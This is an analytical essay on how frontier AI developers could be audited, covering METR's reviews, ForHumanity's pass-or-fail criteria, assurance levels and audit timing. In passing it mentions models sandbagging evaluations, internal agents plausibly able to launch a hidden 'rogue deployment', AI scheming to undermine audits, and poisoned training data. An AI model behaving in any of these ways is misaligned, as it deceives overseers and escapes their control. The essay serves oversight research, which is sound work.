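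The threat of losing a licence is supposed to stop verifiers from being lenient. For the threat to work, the government has to notice when a verifier is lenient, and catastrophes are too rare to reveal it. The government would have to inspect the verifiers' methods instead. That requires much of the technical expertise that the government was using private verifiers to make up for, although checking the work of five verifiers should take fewer people than doing all the work itself.

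Another remedy is to change who chooses the auditor. Stein and colleagues point out that auditors chosen by the developer can win repeat business by being lenient, while those chosen by a public body have to win it through quality. They suggest appointing auditors from a pool of private firms according to their expertise. This would preserve some competition while preventing developers from choosing a lenient auditor. A proposal in AI Frontiers would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would stand to lose money if they misjudged the risk.

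### Who could do the work now

AVERI does not intend to become a regular auditor, which leaves few organisations with relevant experience. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access to models as ordinary users. The few with early or privileged access focused much more on what models could do than on how companies were run.

METR's website lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leadership and policy team. Stein and colleagues assume that collecting evidence on a single threat, such as help with biological weapons, could occupy up to a dozen auditors. If each threat needed a dozen, METR's entire technical staff could investigate about two threats at a time, at one developer.

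METR has nevertheless done a lot in the past year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. METR's home page also lists tests of the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their agents, and an investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face.

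Some of these engagements are much lighter than others. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before Anthropic released it. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR was not paid for the work.

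METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, a stricter rule than AVERI's, but it does use large amounts of free computing credit from the companies. Governments already pay for some of its work, since the UK AI Security Institute is one of its funders and METR earns a little from advising the European Union's AI Office.

A small organisation also has to guard valuable secrets. In March 2026, attackers stole a METR access key for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. Two months later, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes neither attack obtained sensitive information, but it treated both as near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. An auditor with access to several developers' unreleased work would be a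 more attractive target than METR was then.

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI are the obvious public candidates. In some of their tests, they have had more access than most private evaluators get, including to models' written reasoning and internal company documents. Public inspection is attractive because inspectors could have the power to demand evidence, but companies take part in these tests voluntarily, so neither body has had that power. Apollo Research, a British organisation, specialises in testing whether models deceive the people who use or supervise them. In 2025 it worked with OpenAI on measuring and reducing covert misbehaviour by models. Its expertise would be valuable for one part of an audit, but others would have to do the rest.

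Commercial firms are starting to evaluate AI developers. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as one of its evaluators, along with METR and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. Accounting firms already know how to check whether a committee met, what it saw and whether it had the authority to stop a release, and Stein and colleagues think governance audits can draw on these established practices. Underwriters Laboratories is a useful precedent for testing companies, since manufacturers pay for its certificates because buyers avoid products without them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors who lack some of the needed expertise could subcontract or form consortia, so an accounting firm might examine the company while a specialist tested its models.

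A large consulting firm is likely to want other work from the clients it audits, including the advisory work that ForHumanity's rules forbid.

### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

In a February 2026 report on the risks of its models, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. An AI that could do researchers' jobs might greatly speed up the creation of more powerful AI, or of weapons. Opus 4.6 was too capable for most of Anthropic's tests of this ability to be useful, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

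METR officially began reviewing that section on 6 March. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that a small team received a confidential document containing Anthropic's internal review of the report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster AI research, and the survey questions. The team could discuss these with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. It also had material from an earlier review of a different report, including five passages missing from that report's public version and answers to more than two dozen questions.

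The survey was weak evidence. Its most important question asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest possible answer was a chance of less than 50%. Employees who put the chance at one in a thousand and at 45% would have given the same answer, so the survey couldn't show that the risk was very low. METR also objected that AI could dramatically speed up research well before it replaced every researcher.

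Five of the 16 employees had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from its correspondence with the company that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short of it. This is a good example of the value of confidential access, because a reader of the public report could not have discovered it. However, METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it still depended on Anthropic's account of them.

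METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim, but agreed with the claim because of its own test results for Opus 4.6 and because the public had used the model for months without anyone credibly reporting that it had automated a dangerous field of research. This verdict is more informative than a pass or fail. ForHumanity's rules would have required an auditor to withhold the certificate if a claim was true but inadequately supported.

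METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and finished versions on 27 April. It published the review on 8 May, nine weeks after starting. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. Brundage and colleagues expect private auditors to keep pace better than governments would, but this review fell behind even though METR is a capable private reviewer and examined only one section of one report.

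METR and Anthropic had a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and METR could have told readers if anything had been removed. Anthropic also had the chance to respond during the review, which ForHumanity would forbid. METR published one version judging the report as it stood and another that assumed Anthropic would correct its description of the survey. Such exchanges could let an auditor coach its client, but this one was likely to make the public report more accurate, and the original criticism stayed public.

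METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report did not cover the sections on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic later found that the report had overlooked the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers, on which its filters against bioweapons requests had been off. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company now rates the risk its models posed in February as "low" instead of "very low". METR's review could not have caught the omission, but someone who heard only that METR had reviewed the report might have thought the review covered all of it.

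METR's access has grown since then. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. For a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, this included figures on training and computing power, test scores for internal models, and interviews with staff, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

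The public saw less of the evidence this time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern about research methods. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Readers have to trust METR for the rest, as they would any auditor of confidential material, but the company under review decided what readers could see.

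Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has also disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges writes that an accountant with comparably close ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

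The complaint about authority is the hardest to answer. METR has published criticism of Anthropic, which counts against the idea that friendship has silenced it. But it examined what Anthropic agreed to show it, under terms that Anthropic accepted voluntarily. A law could change that by giving the auditor a right to the evidence, while hiring more staff or moving to another building would not. A non-profit or a commercial firm could hold such a right, as could a government agency.

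## What the auditor checks and what it needs to see

An auditor with a right to evidence still has to decide what to ask for and how to judge it. ForHumanity wants to settle most of this in advance, with written rules that a developer either meets or doesn't. Brundage and colleagues would leave more of it to the auditor. Their audits also need more access, because an auditor can't judge how well a whole company handles danger from documents alone.

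### ForHumanity's pass-or-fail rules

In Carrier's 2019 plan, a staff member would run each of the five areas, from ethics to cybersecurity, holding daily office hours and moderating a permanent online discussion. When the head of an area thought the participants agreed on a rule, each of them could consent or dissent. Only a rule that reached consensus would go to the board, along with the record of dissent.

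The head of an area also had the job of reducing dissent over time, so the person who proposed a rule would manage its critics. Dissent might fall because critics changed their minds or because they stopped turning up. Either could look like consensus, so the board would have to ask which had happened.

With yes-or-no rules, a developer knows what it has to do. Leniency by an auditor is also easier to detect, because a second auditor with the same evidence should reach the same answer.

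ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023) sorts the rules into three kinds, and a company passes each in a different way:

- A SHALL rule is a requirement. It comes from a law or regulation, or protects people in a way that ForHumanity considers non-negotiable and feasible. A company that doesn't meet it fails.
- A SHOULD rule is a recommendation. A company can pass by following it, or by recording that it knows the risk of not following it, accepts that risk and can explain why the risk is tolerable.
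- A MAY rule offers a choice in which neither option is better in itself. The company passes by recording its choice, with the pros and cons.

A company can therefore pass two of the three kinds with a well-argued document. Someone who sees only the certificate can't tell whether the company followed a recommendation or explained why it didn't.

ForHumanity lists six kinds of evidence: contracts, correspondence, internal logs, procedure manuals, public documents and physical tests. A physical test can mean examining the record of a past event, watching staff perform a task such as restoring a backup, or testing the equipment directly. A high-level policy isn't enough to show that a company does what it promises. For important decisions, the auditor looks for minutes of the debate, a note of the remaining risk and proof that somebody carried the decision out. A company doesn't pass if it agrees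 on a remedy for a danger but never applies it.

A company has to satisfy a SHALL rule "sufficiently", and the auditor decides what is sufficient, so the rules are less binary than the results. ForHumanity publishes templates and thresholds to help, but they don't bind the auditor. Readers of the certificate are unlikely to notice this use of judgement. An auditor or developer who thinks a rule is wrong can appeal to ForHumanity's executive director, whose decision stands for a year.

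### Three principles for what the rules should cover

Falco and colleagues proposed that audits of highly automated systems should serve three principles: assessment, audit trail and adherence.

Before anyone uses the system, the developer assesses it by listing the ways it could hurt people and ranking them by likelihood and severity, then reduces the worst risks. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a well-understood feature is safe. But automated systems end up in situations that nobody specified, so developers also need stress tests. If a system keeps learning, somebody has to check that the assumptions behind the assessment still hold. Falco and colleagues wanted something like a building code to set minimum specifications, and acknowledged that nobody had written one.

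The audit trail works like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators can learn why a system failed. A medical device would record every keypress, with the time and its sensor readings. Financial firms already record each trade, but may also need to record how a machine helped make the decision. People would still have to interview witnesses and interpret the data. Falco and colleagues wanted companies to publish anonymised records of accidents and near-misses. That goes further than American aviation, where disclosure of individual incidents is voluntary and the public sees only an analysis of the combined data.

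Adherence means following the law wherever the system runs. A robot in an assisted-living home, for instance, might have to follow both a city's privacy rules and the health sector's regulations. An oversight board for each industry would rule on doubtful cases.

ForHumanity defers to local law even on principles it supports. For example, it supports gender equality but will leave it out of the criteria for a country that does not accept it. This respects the government where it is elected, but it means that "compliant" can describe quite different behaviour in two countries, which is awkward when a developer sells the same general-purpose model in both.

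### Turning a promise into a rule

Suppose a developer promises to test its models for dangerous capabilities before release. An auditor can't yet give this a yes or a no, because the promise leaves open which models count, which capabilities are dangerous and who sees the results. A rule-writer might turn it into the following:

> Before anyone outside the development team, including other company staff, uses a model version, the developer SHALL complete every test on its published list of dangerous-capability tests. A named officer with the authority to stop the release SHALL then review the results and approve the release in writing.

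This is an illustration, not one of ForHumanity's criteria. Two weaker rules could go with it: the developer SHOULD have an outside organisation repeat some of the tests, and it MAY use another AI model to grade the answers.

The auditor would ask for:

- a register of every model version and the date people began to use it, to compare with the server logs
- the published list of tests, and the manual that tells staff how to run them
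- dated results for each version, including the model's full answers and the settings used
- the contract with any outside tester, and the tester's report
- minutes of the release meeting, showing what people argued and what risk remained
- the officer's written approval, and proof that the officer could have refused.

The auditor could also watch staff run a test, or rerun a few itself. The developer fails if even one version lacks a result, and passes if everything is in order.

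A pass would show that the company kept records, finished its tests on time and made somebody responsible, but it would leave open the most important question, whether the models are dangerous.

The developer wrote the list of tests, and the tests may be poor. A model that fails a written virology exam might still talk an amateur through a laboratory procedure. The testers may not have tried hard enough to draw out what the model can do, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The model may also have seen the questions during training, which would make its score weak evidence of how it would do on new ones.

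The rule also doesn't require the officer to act on a bad result, so an officer could read alarming scores, approve the release and still comply. The developer could also skip the outside testers, write a page on why the risk was tolerable, and still comply with the SHOULD rule.

Adding a limit to the rule, such as forbidding release if the model completes more than 20% of a set of hacking tasks, would let the auditor give a yes-or-no answer. But somebody would have to justify choosing 20%, and nobody knows how well a score on such tasks predicts real attacks.

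### The objection that rules become box-ticking

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that fixed standards for AI audits can be harmful as well as insufficient. Several organisations write standards that are inconsistent with each other, the standards go out of date, and companies can still cite them as proof of safety.

They give four reasons why standards become outdated. Developers change their products quickly. In less than a year, for example, ChatGPT got a new underlying model, learned to interpret images and gained an image generator. Larger models can develop abilities that nobody predicted. Users find new ways to run a model, as in early 2023, when a program called AutoGPT linked several copies of a language model to carry out plans with many steps, which no internal audit of the model had tested for. Finally, other technologies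 improve, so a model that can write code may pose no biological threat until better tools for biological design appear.

Fixed standards can also change behaviour for the worse. If safety work costs money and the limit is 20%, a developer has a reason to stop at 19%. If the tests are public, later models may be trained on them, or on similar questions, and score well without being any safer.

Manheim and colleagues want a standing board to keep the standards up to date, as the Financial Accounting Standards Board does when a new accounting problem arises. It would set broad principles, such as being open about training data and committing in advance to safety measures for each stage of a release. Minimum rules would sit under the principles, and the board would interpret them in hard cases. Developers, regulators, auditors and the public would take part. Manheim and colleagues cite accounting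 research in which standards based on principles led to better audits than standards based on detailed rules.

They also want auditors to examine how a company builds its models, because important faults can be hidden in the finished product. For example, an attacker can tamper with training data in ways that are imperceptible in the final model. The auditor would survey employees about safety and read the company's own reports of failures. If there are no such reports, the auditor should be suspicious, because a careful company catches some problems itself.

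Proposals differ on how to handle faults that a developer fixes during the audit. Carrier planned to give companies time to fix their shortfalls before a failure became public. Manheim and colleagues would have the auditor report the fault even if the developer had fixed it, since a company that presents an unsafe system for audit has already failed to build a safe one. Their argument is stronger when the fault is dangerous, because a patch may remove only a symptom and other developers can't learn from a problem they never hear about.

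Their diagnosis is more convincing than their remedy, because a board can be slow too. They acknowledge that standards from NIST, the American standards agency, have not kept up with digital securities, and that a board would not by itself stop industry from capturing the rules. ForHumanity is also a standing body that revises its criteria, so the complaint about static standards only partly applies to it. The harder problem for ForHumanity is that some questions have no yes-or-no answer yet, and more frequent board meetings would not change that.

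Carrier argued in 2019 that where experts can't agree on what is safe, an audit can still require disclosure, because an auditor can establish whether a company disclosed something. For example, the rule could require the developer to publish how it chose its tests, how long the testers spent on them and what they found, so that the public could "choose which shade of gray they prefer".

Disclosure works well when the customer is also the one at risk. A hospital, for example, can compare two developers' disclosures and buy from the more careful one. But disclosure is poorly suited to the gravest dangers, because the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered virus never chose how much risk to accept. Detailed test results may also help attackers. Manheim and colleagues warn that if a rule names a particular method to disclose, companies will adopt that method, report that they used it and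 investigate no further.

### Relying on the auditor's judgement

Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria for frontier AI that were detailed enough to audit against. They still want auditors to start from written criteria, drawn from laws, industry standards, expert advice and the company's own promises. But auditors would choose their own methods, decide what counts as success and widen the audit if they found something unexpected. In the example, the auditor would design new tests for dangerous capabilities and judge whether the developer's tests could have found them.

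The auditor could use this freedom to fit the conclusion to the results. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that auditors record their questions, measures and thresholds before they see any results. Developers would promise not to look at the auditor's test questions or train on them. The auditor could plant identifiable text among the questions and later check whether a new model had learned it.

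The developer would also get a fixed opportunity to correct factual mistakes in the draft, and its objections could go into the final record. ForHumanity allows no feedback during an audit, which protects the auditor from pressure but lets simple errors through.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that giving auditors more discretion makes it easier for developers to shop for a sympathetic one. They recommend measuring whether competent auditors who see the same evidence reach the same conclusion, but they report no measurements. If auditors often disagree, a verdict will depend heavily on which firm the developer hired, and the case for yes-or-no rules will be much stronger.

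The checks are probably best divided by subject between fixed rules and expert judgment. Fixed rules work well for checking whether every version has a test record and whether an officer approved it. An expert should judge whether the tests were any good, because a fixed rule for that will mostly produce paperwork.

### Why a good audit of one model can mislead

An auditor may describe one part of a company accurately and still give readers the wrong idea of the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

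The first mistake, called portfolio blindness, is to audit only the company's best-behaved system. A developer has many models at once, including early versions, versions for particular customers and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. Anthropic made this kind of mistake when its February risk report overlooked the contractors' platforms.

Configuration drift happens when the model stays the same but the system around it changes. A developer can connect a new tool, relax a filter or send some users to a different model. The auditor may therefore have tested a set-up that customers never used, or used for only a week.

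A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts seems safe. A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat but carry it out in small steps when it works as an agent, using several tools over many hours. Testing a worrying model on its own can instead overstate the risk, because strong controls around it may keep the risk low.

The last error is about security. A company may protect its public service well but leave the servers that store its models exposed. A thief who copied a model could run it without the filters the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen.

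To avoid these errors, they want a lead auditor to study models and systems, computing hardware, and governance together. The auditor might find a large training run that nobody had mentioned in records of how a company used its chips, or learn from interviews that the officer who approves releases has never felt able to refuse one.

METR also planned, in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), to assess the risk of losing control of AI for each company as a whole instead of for a single model. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents that four developers used internally in early 2026 plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge. Testing the developers' public products could not have established this.

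The overall verdict of a company-wide audit can hide one bad product. A hospital choosing diagnostic software mainly wants to know about that software, so ForHumanity's narrower certificate, which states its boundaries, may serve it better. Governments worried about theft or internal use need the company-wide audit. Brundage and colleagues accept that some audits will cover only part of a company, provided the auditor explains what must be true for the findings to apply to the rest.

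### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which depend heavily on how much access the auditor has. With black-box access, the auditor sends requests to a model and sees only its responses. With grey-box access, the auditor also sees some of the model's internal workings. With white-box access, the auditor sees all of them, including the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. The last column of the table updates their January 2026 estimates.

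| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, plus their written reasoning; power to switch filters off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; hidden systems | In use since 2025 |
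| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of logs and training data; records of computing use; staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; broken policies in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; secret training runs | Expected by mid-2026; partly demonstrated, for one kind of risk |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception; tampered monitoring or hardware | Early 2027 at best; now looks later |
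| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records throughout; several independent teams; short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography | Late 2027 at best; still a research problem |

The testing rule shows the difference between levels. At AAL-1, the auditor runs some tests and mostly trusts the developer's records. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the developer's own tests, asks staff how they really made the decision, and checks that the model under audit is the one customers get. At AAL-3, the auditor would watch release decisions as they happened. At AAL-4, the auditor would assume the developer was trying to cheat and would still expect to detect the cheating.

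Each level costs more than the one below. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. AAL-1 is a low standard, and they note that some other fields would not call it an audit. One of their first examples is METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work.

They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by early to mid-2026 if somebody invested in protecting secrets and standardising methods. METR has since done several parts of AAL-2. It has read models' unedited reasoning at four developers and interviewed staff at Anthropic, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise from August to October.

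These exercises fall short of a full AAL-2 audit. The pilot with four developers covered one month, while AAL-2 takes several. METR focused on whether people might lose control of AI systems and gave less attention to theft or to criminals misusing the models. It also relied on the developers' consent. AAL-2 access is therefore possible for at least one kind of risk when the developer is willing and the reviewer is a specialist, but these exercises were much more limited than a routine audit of a whole company.

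It was estimated that AAL-3 might be reached by early 2027 if large investments began soon. AAL-3 requires funding to come from someone other than the audited company, and METR meets this condition by refusing payment. But METR can't examine whatever it likes for years. Since 2027 is only weeks away, the estimate now looks too early.

Until audits reach the higher levels, they will depend on the developer's honesty. Brundage and colleagues state that even an AAL-2 auditor assumes the company is not actively deceiving anyone. An AAL-2 audit could catch a careless developer but would probably miss one that had hidden a training run and told its staff to keep quiet.

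The AI systems might also deceive the auditor. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought it would be at least a few months before AI could undermine an audit through very sophisticated scheming. METR's finding about rogue deployments concerns a simpler kind of misbehaviour, but it suggests there may not be much time left.

### How an auditor can look without leaking

Deeper access puts more at risk for the developer. A leaked model could be worth billions of dollars to a competitor, and an auditor with several clients might carry one developer's methods to another. Export controls may also prevent auditors who are foreign nationals from seeing certain information.

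Other industries already use ordinary precautions to protect confidential information. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work in the developer's offices or on monitored laptops that it supplies. Different people could examine different secrets, so that no one person could leak them all. Companies planning a merger already use "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but stay out of decisions where that information would create a conflict of interest. Auditors would sign confidentiality agreements and face penalties for breaking them.

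The auditor also needs to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that can watch the tests on its own computers can prepare its next model for them. A secure testing environment therefore has to hide the questions from the developer as well as the model from the auditor. One technique uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip where a program can run without either side seeing the other's data. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

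A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer might first publish a digital fingerprint of the audited model, and later prove that the model on its servers matches, without showing anyone the weights. Brundage and colleagues say the method needs to become much more efficient before it is practical at scale. A proof also covers only the statement it was designed to prove, so it could miss something that a human auditor might notice while reading the logs.

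ForHumanity tells auditors to keep encrypted copies of the evidence so that someone can check their work later. In an audit of a frontier developer, these copies would give thieves a second place to steal the evidence from, and attackers have already targeted METR. Leaving the evidence with the developer is safer from theft, but a later reviewer then has to trust the developer not to alter it.

A developer could also use secrecy as an excuse to refuse access. If it refuses without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may. In audits at the highest levels, they would also have auditors pick random samples of the logs, instead of accepting the developer's selection, and pay rewards to employees who reveal what the company left out.

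Secrecy affects the public most directly when it limits what auditors can publish. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes the terms for outside testers of OpenAI's GPT-5. They received early versions of the model and the final candidates, and could ask OpenAI not to keep their data where that was technically feasible. But a nondisclosure agreement required them to get OpenAI's approval to publish anything from before the release. They could freely publish tests that they ran independently on the released model, but the public was already using it by then.

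METR's assessment of four developers had similar limits. According to a METR thread reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could approve which confidential evidence became public. METR stated that the companies had not removed information important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. That statement is valuable because readers could not otherwise tell whether a missing detail mattered to the conclusions.

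Manheim and colleagues would go further and have the confidentiality agreements themselves published, so that readers know what an auditor is not allowed to tell them. They want regulators and the public to demand this through a body that sets common standards, because auditors are in a weak position to insist on it while negotiating for access.

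## How repeated audit cycles would work

An audit report describes a company as it was on certain dates, but the company keeps changing. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, outside assessments of frontier AI were one-off, and that companies often updated their systems without giving assessors access to the new versions. ForHumanity addresses this by issuing certificates that expire and by setting rules for the period before they do.

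### One cycle, step by step

Carrier outlined the cycle in a few sentences in 2019, and the 2023 manual from ForHumanity supplies most of the detail.

The developer begins by choosing what it wants certified. It draws a diagram of the data flowing into and out of the system, marks the system's boundaries, and justifies in writing its decision to leave out any connected system. These boundaries go into its contract with the auditor, and they must not mislead the public. The developer also promises in an engagement letter to meet the criteria on time and to use the certification mark only in agreed ways.

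At an opening meeting, the auditor confirms the scope, its own impartiality and the names of everyone taking part. Its plan lists the documents it expects to see, the dates of physical tests, and any access it needs to buildings or networks. Each criterion specifies the kind of evidence to check, and the auditor may use a different kind only if that gives more assurance.

The auditor then makes a finding on each rule, and the developer fails if any SHALL rule is unmet. At a closing meeting, the auditor presents its report and either a certificate or a letter of non-compliance. The report lists the software and hardware versions inspected, the inspection dates, any departures from the plan and, if the developer failed, the deficiencies. The auditor keeps a copy for seven years.

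The manual drops two parts of the 2019 plan. Under that plan, companies would have had time to fix faults before the verdict, though Carrier didn't say how long, and those that didn't fix them would have publicly failed. Carrier had called public failure crucial to protecting people from dangerous AI, but under the manual a developer may keep a failure confidential unless the law requires publication.

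A certificate lasts 12 months unless the law sets another period. Illinois has also chosen a yearly interval for audits of large frontier developers, and the European Union has done the same for large online platforms.

During the year, the developer has to keep monitoring the system and updating its records. ForHumanity sets no schedule for auditor visits between audits, so the auditor will mostly learn of problems from the developer, a complaint or a regulator. To discourage neglect, the auditor has to state in the report that systemic monitoring failures will rule out future certification.

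The auditor can send the developer a dated written warning that states the remedy it expects and the deadline. Grounds for a warning include misuse of the certification mark, missing records, a privacy breach, and performance outside the limits that the developer agreed to. If the developer misses the deadline, the auditor may withdraw the certificate. It may also withdraw the certificate because of fraud, regulatory action, a successful lawsuit about the system, or a material change in how the developer governs the system.

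Five of the grounds for a warning, including missing records and privacy breaches, are also grounds for withdrawing the certificate, and the auditor decides whether to warn or withdraw. One auditor might therefore give a developer a month to fix a breach while another cancels the certificate for the same breach, even though ForHumanity wants yes-or-no rules so that auditors will agree.

The developer goes through the whole certification process again after 12 months. It needs a new certification sooner if the system's scope, nature, context or purpose changes significantly. It may also need one sooner if another company buys the developer, a regulator intervenes, somebody complains, or ForHumanity sees cause for concern.

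One company's certificate can also depend on another's. Under ForHumanity's scheme for British data-protection law, a company that builds a supplier's AI component into its product has to show that the component is certified separately. If the supplier loses that certificate, its customers may have trouble renewing theirs.

### How "no feedback" fits with time to remedy

ForHumanity states that during an audit there is "no feedback loop to the company", so the auditor doesn't tell the developer how to improve while it is collecting and judging evidence. Once the auditor has reached a decision, it explains what was wrong, and ForHumanity gives the developer time to fix it.

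A developer that fails when applying for a certificate gets the list of deficiencies and can take it to a pre-audit adviser, who may coach the developer as much as it likes before it applies again. A developer that fails when it already holds a certificate gets a warning and a deadline. In both cases, the auditor puts its finding in writing before the developer starts fixing the problems.

The separation isn't complete. The auditor states the expected remedy in a warning, so it later has to judge a solution that it proposed. When the criteria change, the auditor may also give its client "compliance guidance", which is close to what an adviser sells.

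The ban on feedback could also be dangerous if auditors took it literally. An auditor might discover in the first week that anyone on the internet could reach the server holding a model's weights, and say nothing until the closing meeting. An exception for urgent hazards would reduce the auditor's independence only slightly, provided the auditor still recorded the fault and counted it in the verdict.

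Brundage and colleagues expect the auditor and the company to collaborate more, and they allow the company to fix faults before the auditor publishes the results. They cite penetration testing as one precedent, in which a company pays experts to break into its systems and the two sides repair the weaknesses as they go. If the company and the auditor can't settle a disagreement, an arbitrator would decide it while the rest of the audit continues.

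Letting a developer fix faults before the audit report is published gets them fixed sooner, and the report describes the company as it is now. But the report may also make the company look better run than it was when the auditor arrived. Suppose the auditor discovers that a developer released three models without testing them, and the developer quickly tests all three. The auditor can truthfully report that every model has a test record, but readers wouldn't learn that the release process had failed three times. The developer might also learn to skip its own checks and fix only what the auditor notices.

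Penetration testing has less of this problem because the client is the one hackers would rob, so it wants accurate findings. A developer that commissions an audit for outsiders to read may care more about getting a favorable report.

It is probably best to let the developer fix problems before publication but to publish the original finding too, as Manheim and colleagues recommend. METR came close to this with the two versions of its review of Anthropic's February risk report.

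### When the rules change between audits

The audit criteria can also change between audits. Under the 2019 plan, ForHumanity's board would settle the current rules every quarter. Under the 2023 manual, if a government has approved the criteria, only that government can change them. Otherwise, ForHumanity announces changes and tells its certified auditors and licensed firms immediately, while developers are responsible for finding out themselves. A developer with a valid certificate has until its next annual audit to comply.

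The delay gives developers a stable target, since few companies could rebuild their release process every three months. However, two companies with the same seal may be following different rules. Suppose a new rule takes effect on 15 March. A company renewing its certificate on 1 April has to meet the rule right away, while a company that renewed on 1 March has almost a year to comply. If renewals are spread evenly over the year, the average wait is six months. A company could also face four quarterly revisions at once when it renews.

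Waiting a year does little harm if the rule is about keeping meeting minutes, but it could be dangerous if the rule responds to a newly discovered kind of attack. ForHumanity might avoid the delay by declaring a "cause for concern" and requiring early recertification, but the manual doesn't define the phrase. A shorter deadline for urgent rules would be clearer.

Auditors may also start work before the rules are ready. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed in December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. The dates they set for control standards are in January, after the auditors are due to be hired.

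### Why a yearly audit goes stale

A change is material if it is large enough that an earlier audit's conclusion may no longer hold. Examples are a new underlying model, a new tool or a looser filter. Suppose material changes happen at random times, with an average of λ a year. The chance that none has happened by *t* years after the audit is e^(−λt). If the auditor returns every *T* years, the average of that chance over the interval is the share of time in which the last audit still describes the system:

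(1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

If a system changes materially six times a year, a yearly audit describes the current version about 17% of the time, or two months a year. Quarterly audits raise this to 52%. The table gives the share for other rates of change.

| Material changes a year | Yearly audit | Half-yearly | Quarterly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 79% | 88% | 94% | 98% |
| 3.3 | 29% | 49% | 68% | 87% |
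| 6 | 17% | 32% | 52% | 79% |
| 24 | 4% | 8% | 17% | 43% |

Nobody has measured how often a frontier developer makes material changes, and the rate depends on what counts as material. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, or about 3.3 releases a year. Counting new tools and changes to filters could easily bring the total to six, or to 24.

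The formula's figures are too high because it assumes the auditor publishes immediately. METR took nine weeks to review one section of Anthropic's report. If the results come out two months after the auditor collected the evidence, the 52% for quarterly audits falls to 19%. Auditing monthly with the same delay would raise it only to 29%, while auditing quarterly with a two-week delay would raise it to 41%. An auditor with limited staff might therefore do more good by reporting faster than by visiting more often.

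In other respects the formula is too harsh. Changes tend to cluster around a release, which leaves longer quiet periods than random timing would. The formula also treats any material change as if it invalidated the whole audit, although a new model has little bearing on whether the board reads its safety reports.

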